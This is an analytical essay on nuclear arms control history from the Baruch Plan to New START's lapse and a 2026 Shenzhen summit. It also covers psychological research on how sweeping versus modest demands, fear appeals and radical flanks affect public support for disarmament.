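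Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan with the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators. Each government's plan required the other side to take the main risk first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that neither government changed its position in the next six months. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the report from going further.

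Baruch's demand on the veto looks like one designed to be refused, whether or not he meant it that way. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically irrelevant, because if a country broke the agreement, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch could have dropped the demand without losing much, but he had stressed it so often in public that it was hard for him to compromise. American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest of the plan, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history. By the middle of the year, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviets also valued the talks for their publicity.

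A smaller deal was probably not available. The Soviet position did soften a little. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes papers from Stalin's files showing that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

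A limit on the number of weapons would have been an obvious compromise. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, so even a generous limit could have prevented most of the buildup. But the Soviet Union had no bombs yet, so it could have accepted only a limit that let it build some. American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and had little reason to agree to that. Baruch's terms made an agreement even less likely, but the talks would probably have failed without them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough on its own.

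### The disarmament packages of the 1950s

Large plans did more damage in the following decade. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration decided it would suspend hydrogen bomb tests only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement. The next year Soviet leaders said the two sides could settle the question of testing separately. In August 1957 the Western powers offered to suspend tests, but only as part of a package that also restricted the production of material for bombs, and the Soviet Union refused.

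American officials had tried for something smaller that spring. In a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the American delegation offered to compromise with other countries on a first step. Harold Stassen, who led the delegation, gave the memorandum to the Soviets before the allies had approved it. Britain and West Germany were furious, and Washington temporarily recalled him.

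In 1958, a year with more than 100 nuclear tests, Eisenhower agreed to negotiate on testing separately from other disarmament measures. The talks brought a pause in testing that autumn and eventually led to the partial test ban of 1963. Tying a test ban to those other measures had therefore probably delayed it, though perhaps not for long, since nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted adequate inspection in 1956.

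In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of a British and French plan, including ceilings on armed forces. Four months later the United States withdrew its support for all its earlier proposals while it reviewed them. Critics concluded that the United States had never expected the Soviet Union to accept. US officials explained that inspectors could no longer find hidden stocks of bombs, which the Soviet Union had admitted in its own proposal. Both may be true, but a government that withdraws its proposals after a rival makes concessions gives others a reason to doubt its next offer.

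In September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev went much further and proposed that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. This became known as general and complete disarmament, and by 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States had both presented draft treaties. Each draft included a term that the other side was almost sure to refuse. The Soviet draft would have eliminated all missiles and bombers able to carry nuclear weapons in the first stage, along with all foreign bases, which would have ended the American military presence in Europe. The American draft began with a 30 percent cut in major weapons and let inspectors check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, which Soviet officials called spying.

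Yet in those same years the two countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, set up the hotline and agreed on the partial test ban. Khrushchev's speech had also listed several limited steps in case other governments were not ready for complete disarmament. The demand for complete disarmament did little harm here because nobody made the smaller agreements conditional on it.

### Reykjavik and the treaty that followed

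In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any land-based medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had not yet deployed its own, so many people, including Secretary of State Alexander Haig, assumed that Moscow would refuse. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes a compromise that the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed during a walk outside Geneva in the summer of 1982. Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up its fastest new missile, the Pershing II. Both governments rejected the idea. American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

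This complicates the view that demanding everything yields nothing. A smaller deal was at least conceivable in 1982, and Reagan's total demand helped prevent it. But in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted that demand, and the resulting treaty was better than the one Nitze had sketched. The delay meant five years of extra danger, and the treaty depended on a change of Soviet leader that nobody could have counted on in 1982.

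The new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, written that year, said the two sides' positions on space-based missile defenses "seem irreconcilable". In October, Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik and agreed in principle to halve their long-range forces and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. They then discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev insisted on a single package that also confined American work on space-based defenses to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement on any of it.

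Gorbachev delayed the INF Treaty by linking medium-range missiles to the rest of the Reykjavik package. He dropped that link in February 1987, which made the treaty possible, and he and Reagan signed it in December. The ceilings in START I also came from Reykjavik. Talking about abolition had not prevented these smaller agreements, and may have helped by showing each leader how far the other would go.

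Nogee, who co-wrote the "joker" argument, argues in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy* that Gorbachev's proposals also had a propaganda purpose. He thought Moscow wanted to build a psychological barrier in the West against using nuclear weapons, with or without an agreement. Even if he was right, the missiles were still destroyed. A government may be willing to carry out a proposal that is also good publicity, and the surest way to find out is to accept it.

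### Iran and North Korea

The Iran deal of 2015 is the clearest case of a government giving up a working agreement for a better one that never came. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The Obama administration estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying.

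Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, objecting that its main limits were temporary and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands for a new agreement, including an end to all enrichment and the withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stockpile contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount inspectors treat as enough for one bomb.

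Trump's objections had some merit, since a permanent deal would have been better than a temporary one. But the caps on enrichment and stockpiles would have lasted until 2031, leaving more than a decade to negotiate an extension. European governments had been discussing a supplementary agreement with American officials until shortly before he withdrew. By demanding a larger deal, he lost the one already in force. The United States and Israel later bombed Iranian nuclear sites, a far more destructive way to limit enrichment.

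Trump met Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted the main economic sanctions it had adopted since 2016. American officials wanted him to give up all his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and believed he had at least one enrichment plant outside Yongbyon. The summit ended early without an agreement.

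Trump and Kim may both have held out for too much, though people often blame the failure of their talks on Washington's demand for complete disarmament. In his memoir *The Room Where It Happened* (2020), John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser and opposed the offer, recalls that Trump asked whether Kim would accept a partial easing of sanctions. Kim refused, and Bolton thought the two might have reached a deal if Kim had accepted.

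North Korea had an estimated 20 to 30 warheads at the time and now has about 60. If half the growth since then depended on Yongbyon, closing it would have meant 15 to 20 fewer warheads today, although Kim would have kept the ones he already had. That would have justified lifting some sanctions, but perhaps not most of them, because the United States would then have had little left to offer for the rest of his arsenal. A deal in which each side gave up less was probably the best chance, though it is unclear whether Kim would have accepted it.

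### The end of New START and the Shenzhen summit

New START nearly expired in 2021 because the first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that would include China and cover all warheads. The treaty finally lapsed for the same reason. In 2021 it survived because Joe Biden took office about two weeks before the deadline and agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend it for five years. Its terms allowed only one extension, so in 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits informally for another year.

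Trump eventually rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. Ten months after the treaty expired, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

Daily Sabah notes that China has little reason to join because its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If all three accepted New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could deploy about 45 times as many as it does now. If the ceiling were China's present 34, the United States would have to cut its deployed force by 98 percent. Negotiators might find a ceiling in between, but it would take years.

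So Washington passed up an available deal for a larger one that it had no clear way to get. The loss was modest at first, since Putin had not offered inspections. Some American officials wanted freedom to respond to China's buildup, but one more year under the limits would hardly have changed the balance with China and would have given negotiators somewhere to start. Accepting the offer would also have exposed Putin if he was bluffing.

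At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi Jinping called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit*. He, Trump and Putin promised a dialogue, but they set no deadline or format for it and did not commit to a treaty. Their declaration also covered petroleum supplies and reform of the United Nations.

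Even as a statement of intent, this was a step back. The Arms Control Association points out that in 2022 the same three countries, along with Britain and France, named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The five have also held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

Xi's call follows an old pattern. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* says that Russian and Soviet leaders, who usually lagged in military technology, often proposed banning weapons they did not yet have, while the Americans, who were usually ahead, preferred to freeze the existing balance. China has nuclear weapons and is building more, but it would still give up far fewer than its rivals if all were abolished. Xi could safely propose abolition because neither rival was likely to accept.

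There is no public evidence that this demand prevented a smaller deal at the summit. Xi joined the promise of a dialogue without making it conditional on abolition. The Arms Control Association has proposed that the five powers freeze the size of their nuclear forces, but none of the three leaders took this up. The problem at Shenzhen seems to have been less that anyone asked for too much than that nobody had prepared a specific agreement of any size.

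### Whether mistrust explains the failures

Perhaps rivals who distrust each other reject small proposals as readily as large ones, so the size of the demand hardly matters. Alexiev (1985), in *Of arms control, summit meetings, and the politics of make-believe*, argued that arms talks could not achieve what people expected because the Soviet system was inherently insecure. If he was right, asking for less would not have helped.

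Some cases support him. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory. His Open Skies plan did not require either country to give up any weapons, but the Soviets rejected it two weeks later, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). We can test the idea more widely by comparing large and small proposals from the same years, when levels of trust were similar.

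| Years | Large proposal | Result | Smaller proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Cuts in all kinds of forces | Failed | Open Skies; a separate test ban | Failed |
| 1959–63 | General and complete disarmament | Failed | Antarctic Treaty, hotline, partial test ban | Agreed |
| 1981–83 | No medium-range missiles | Failed, then agreed in 1987 | 75 launchers each in Europe | Failed |
| 1986–87 | Abolition of nuclear weapons | Failed | Treaty on medium-range missiles | Agreed |
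| 2025–26 | A treaty that includes China | No talks | One more year of New START's limits | Failed |

Mistrust could explain why both large and small proposals failed in the 1950s and early 1980s, but not why small ones succeeded in 1959–63 and 1986–87 while large ones failed. It also doesn't fit the Iran deal well, because two governments that deeply distrusted each other had reached an agreement that inspectors could check. Smaller demands seem to help when both sides want some agreement, and to make little difference when one side wants none.

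These are only a few famous cases, and people remember dramatic failures better than quiet ones. Nobody can count the small agreements that governments never proposed because they were busy with a large one.

### Warning signs and remedies

A large demand is most suspect when the government making it would not accept its own terms, or adds new terms after a rival concedes. It is also a bad sign if the other side has to make all the early sacrifices, as in Baruch's plan, or if a government abandons an agreement before talks on a replacement have begun. Ambition alone is a poor warning sign, since Reagan and Gorbachev's proposals were as ambitious as anyone's.

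The simplest remedy is to keep an old agreement until a new one is ready. The limits in SALT I expired in October 1977, before the United States and the Soviet Union had finished its successor. Each announced that it would keep to the limits while the talks continued, and neither had to give up its larger aims. Putin proposed much the same in 2025.

Negotiators can also leave out a dispute on which neither side will give way. In the 1960s, American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States dropped its plan for a jointly owned nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the treaty forbid the American weapons already stationed in Europe. CNA counts this understanding as a success, unlike Open Skies.

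If a government fears that a small deal will remove the pressure for a large one, it can put a time limit on the small deal. With North Korea, for example, the United States could have offered to suspend some sanctions for a year while inspectors monitored the closure of Yongbyon, then restored them if Kim refused to discuss his other sites. He might have refused that too, but the United States would have lost little by making the offer and would have learned whether he would accept less relief than he had asked for.

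## What large and small demands do to public support

A demand that no rival will accept can still be useful if it wins over voters, who may then press their government for something smaller, though it can also put voters off. A modest demand may attract more people but leave them thinking that the danger is under control. Most experiments on these effects concern climate change, and very few concern nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, the best evidence is the history of the American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s.

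### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes doubt that a problem is serious because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay tested this idea in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then judged a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, only 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55 percent did, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. Republicans who heard about innovation were also more likely to accept that humans cause climate change, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

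Liberals reacted similarly on gun policy. Supporters of gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Gun-rights supporters tended to do the opposite, according to The NESS (2014), a skeptics' website.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 people each. If 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 20 points either way. There is also a less irrational explanation for the gap, since someone who distrusts the people calling for a carbon tax may suspect that they have exaggerated the warming to get it.

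A newer paper, *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), supports the basic finding. In its four experiments, issues that had not divided Americans by party began to do so once the researchers paired them with a liberal or conservative solution. People thought a problem was more serious if they liked the solution and less serious if they disliked it. Two of the three researchers also ran the original studies, so this is not an independent check.

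None of this shows that people reject a remedy because it is large. Campbell and Kay varied the kind of policy rather than its size, and a huge program of green technology could be a larger undertaking than a small carbon tax. The effect depends on who dislikes the remedy. A call to abolish nuclear weapons might lead people who trust deterrence to think nuclear war less likely and people who distrust it to think war more likely, with little change in the average. That split would make a treaty harder to approve, because the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, which usually requires support from both parties.

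### Alarm, and what people can do about it

Sweeping demands often come with frightening descriptions of what will happen if nobody meets them. Health researchers call such messages fear appeals and have argued about them for decades. Critics think fear makes people defensive and seldom changes what they do, while supporters think it improves attitudes and behavior. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

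*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, mostly supports the use of fear appeals. It combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people in total. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that someone who had seen the frightening message would score higher than someone who hadn't about 58 percent of the time. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, but the review found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired.

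Individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. It also cites an earlier review by Witte and Allen, which found that fear changed behavior, at least when people believed they could protect themselves. Fear appeals also seem to work better when they ask for a one-time action.

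It is harder to change people's behavior than their attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and there a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages most increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media. But none of the 11 messages and exercises increased the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting, and about half reduced it.

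It is less clear whether a frightening message about climate change needs to include a solution. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that psychologists disagree about how frightening messages and solutions combine, and about whether the result depends on a person's outlook.

Theory also gives a reason to worry about describing a danger as hopeless. *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) presents a formal model in which voters find it distressing to believe that climate change is severe, and no policy can make a severe climate as good to live in as a mild one. If voters expect severe change to be catastrophic, they ignore any evidence for it. Politicians who want to keep their jobs then ignore the evidence too, and always choose policies suited to mild change or none.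 If voters expect the consequences to be moderate, politicians can act on what they know. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the experiments suggest that real people are less easily overwhelmed. Still, the model implies that alarm is most likely to fail when people believe that action would make little difference.

Nuclear war comes close to that condition. A parent can have a child vaccinated but can do little alone to prevent a war between Russia and the United States. A campaign that describes burning cities therefore needs to give its audience something to do that could plausibly help.

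### Whether radicals help moderates

A sweeping demand might help even if few people accept it, by making smaller demands look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. A sweeping demand could also make smaller demands look less reasonable, if the public comes to associate the whole movement with its most extreme members.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested both possibilities in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, about 1,100 participants read about an animal rights group. Some read that the group wanted better conditions on factory farms, and others read that it wanted to end all human use of animals for food. The group's tactics also varied, from peaceful marches to blocking offices and dousing delivery trucks with blood. Everyone then read the same description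 of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

| Change in the first group | Average support for the first group | Average support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| From a moderate to a radical agenda | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | About 5.1 either way |
| From moderate to radical tactics | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |

The second experiment used climate groups. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 when the other group used radical tactics and 69 when it did not. In both experiments the gain was about 0.14 standard deviations, so there was about a 54 percent chance that a person who had read about the radical tactics supported the moderates more than a person who had not. The moderates' tactics seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with the moderates more.

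The result for the radical agenda is the most relevant to nuclear weapons, because abolition is a demand rather than a tactic, and most people who campaign for it use peaceful methods. The radical demand greatly reduced support for the group that made it but had almost no effect on support for the moderate group. If the same is true of nuclear weapons, an organization that wants broad membership should be careful about demanding abolition, but abolitionists would do little to reduce support for a separate organization that asks only for a freeze.

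Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that having participants read about the two groups one after the other may have made a positive effect more likely. Outside an experiment, people may remember only that some animal rights activists threw blood at trucks. A moderate group's opponents can also encourage the public to confuse it with the radicals.

A survey conducted around real protests had a similar result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil repeatedly blocked the motorway around London. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, questioned about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and it tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group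 that had missed the protests, so other news that month could have contributed. Like the experiments, the survey concerns disruptive tactics more than ambitious goals.

### Whether small steps lull the public

The best evidence against modest demands comes from Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*. The mild policy in their six experiments was a nudge that would enroll households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when the nudge was also available, even though they could have had both. This included participants in one experiment who were involved in policymaking.

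The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that the problem could be solved at little cost. When participants were told how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced their support for the tax, and they liked the nudge as much as before. A small measure seems to reduce support for a larger one only when its benefits are oversold.

Lower support for a strong policy matters only if it changes what governments do. A mild policy that reduces this support can still be worth proposing if the strong one was unlikely to pass anyway. The same is true of a small treaty that might reduce the pressure for a large one.

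A related claim is that people take one precaution and then stop, which the psychologist Elke Weber called the single action bias. Her evidence came from Illinois farmers who were worried about climate change. They tended to change how they farmed, change how they sold their crops, or favor government action, but seldom did more than one of these. This is weak evidence for the bias, because a farmer who has taken one sensible precaution may have less need for another. The study was also small and did not assign anyone to take a precaution.

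Seth Werfel's survey experiment in Japan (2017) is more convincing. People he asked to report how they saved energy at home were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. But *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) finds that drawing attention to personal green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Weber is also the researcher who proposed the bias. Small steps probably do weaken some people's support for larger ones some of the time, especially if they think the small step has largely solved the problem.

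### From climate change to nuclear weapons

A result from one climate message may not even hold for another climate message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) points out that most persuasion experiments use a single message to represent a whole category, and that the effects of any type of message vary so much that failed replications should be common. The usual effects are also small. The Climate Advocacy Lab, an advocacy group, puts the average at one changed mind for every 43 people who see a message, or about 2 percentage points. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, a 2025 experiment with 935 climate skeptics, reading one news article moved their general attitudes towards concern by only 0.07 standard deviations. Campbell and Kay's 33-point gap looks suspiciously large beside these figures, although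 it measures something different.

Solution aversion probably applies best to nuclear weapons, since researchers have found it with air pollution, crime and issues that had no party label. The Hagmann result is harder to apply. A carbon tax is unpopular because people expect to pay it, so a free alternative is tempting. Few people expect abolition to cost them money. Opponents mostly fear that it would leave their country exposed to attack or blackmail, and a hotline neither calms that fear nor replaces deterrence. A hotline could still make people who worry about an accidental war complacent, if officials described it as a solution.

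A survey respondent can favor both a tax and a nudge without giving anything up, but a government needs a rival's agreement to conclude a treaty. The public often learns what the rival will accept only after negotiations have begun.

### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. She presented this as a first step towards smaller arsenals. The proposal let both countries keep the weapons they already had, and people could understand it without knowing how many warheads fitted on a missile.

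The proposal for a nuclear freeze became very popular. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to support a freeze and disarmament. That autumn ten states voted on freeze proposals, and all but Arizona approved them, though California did so by only 52 to 48 percent. National polls usually found around 70 percent in favor. Support dropped sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat or would end up ahead. Similarly, American support for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons fell when people heard one official argument against it.

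The campaign did less well in Washington. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed a weaker one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. Later that month it voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. That October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside. Walter Mondale supported a freeze in the 1984 election and lost 49 states, mostly for other reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union never froze their arsenals.

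The campaign may still have affected policy. In a radio address in April 1982, as support for the Freeze was spreading, Ronald Reagan said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." He and Gorbachev repeated the first statement jointly in 1985. Talks on long-range weapons opened in June 1982, and in 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half as many as Reagan wanted. But Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons, and many members of Congress thought the Soviet Union could easily destroy the MX in its silos, so it is unclear whether the campaign influenced either him or Congress.

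The fear research helps explain why so many people joined the Freeze. The campaign came at a time of vivid warnings about nuclear war, and it gave frightened people something simple to do, such as signing a petition or voting once in a referendum. Its modest demand also helped, because people could support it and still believe in deterrence. But because the demand was modest, even a successful campaign would have left both countries able to destroy each other.

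### Why some radicals wanted more

In *Raising the Stakes*, four antinuclear activists (Athanasiou, Brook and colleagues, 1981) rejected the Freeze before it peaked and demanded complete nuclear and conventional disarmament. They objected that the Freeze would hardly change the superpowers' ability to wage war, since each side already had plenty of warheads. They put the number of American strategic warheads at 30,000, which was too high because the whole American stockpile was nearer 23,000, but the lower number does not weaken their objection.

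They also thought the Freeze's supporters had no way to make Soviet leaders accept it and had just assumed the leaders would. Complete disarmament has the same problem, but worse, and the essay offers no better answer. They hoped for a movement that could disrupt institutions through protests and strikes, and eventually challenge the nation-state.

Their main worry was political, because they suspected that governments offer arms control to weaken protest. They noted that Washington had agreed to talks with Moscow only after European governments said they needed the talks to persuade a doubtful public to accept new missiles. They warned that concentrating on a limited demand could "eclipse" more radical and inspiring ones, which resembles the crowding out that Hagmann and colleagues later found. Yet they also predicted that a strong movement for total disarmament would lead governments to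 offer plenty of compromises. They meant this as a warning, but anyone who wants smaller arsenals could take it as a reason to welcome such a movement.

There is only limited evidence for abolitionists' fear that more modest demands would eclipse theirs. Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* became a best seller in the spring of 1982, just as the Freeze was growing, so the more modest demand did not keep abolition from getting attention. Both probably benefited from alarm over Reagan's military buildup, which makes it hard to tell whether either helped the other. Interest in both faded once relations with Moscow improved, perhaps because progress made the public complacent, or because there was less danger to worry about.

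Athanasiou and colleagues complained that campaigners who dwelt on the horrors of nuclear war made the bomb seem supernatural and inevitable, when people had deliberately built it. Research on fear appeals gives this complaint some support, since alarm seems to work best on people who think they can do something about the danger. It gives less support to their remedy, because a demand to replace the nation-state is even harder for an ordinary person to act on than a demand for a nuclear freeze.

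### Using abolition against restraint

George Perkovich, who wrote *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* with James Acton, argued in 2025 that opponents of nuclear restraint use talk of abolition to discredit restraint. For example, a senator who dislikes a limit on warheads can ask whether the country would be safe with none, instead of arguing about the limit. Simpson and colleagues note that a movement's opponents may try to tie its moderates to its radicals, but their participants heard from no such opponents, so the experiments cannot show how well the tactic works. Albertson's complaint about tying arms control to disarmament reflects the same concern.

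In 2009, Barack Obama called in Prague for a world without nuclear weapons, though he said it might not come in his lifetime. His opponents attacked the goal as naive, but the Senate approved New START the next year by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. The president's call for abolition therefore did not prevent a limit on nuclear weapons. It may have made the limit more expensive. To win votes, Obama promised to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, although he might have had to offer something similar without the Prague speech.

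The treaty's end fits Perkovich's argument less well, because the American officials who let it lapse were mainly concerned about China, and would have been even if nobody had ever proposed abolition. The lapse left the two countries with no bilateral nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in decades, as 23 former officials and experts warned in the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026).

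Supporters of a limit can protect it from this tactic by defending it with arguments that a believer in deterrence would accept, as the Arms Control Association did with its proposed freeze on strategic launchers. People who want abolition can also support such a freeze, but the argument for it does not depend on the argument for abolition.
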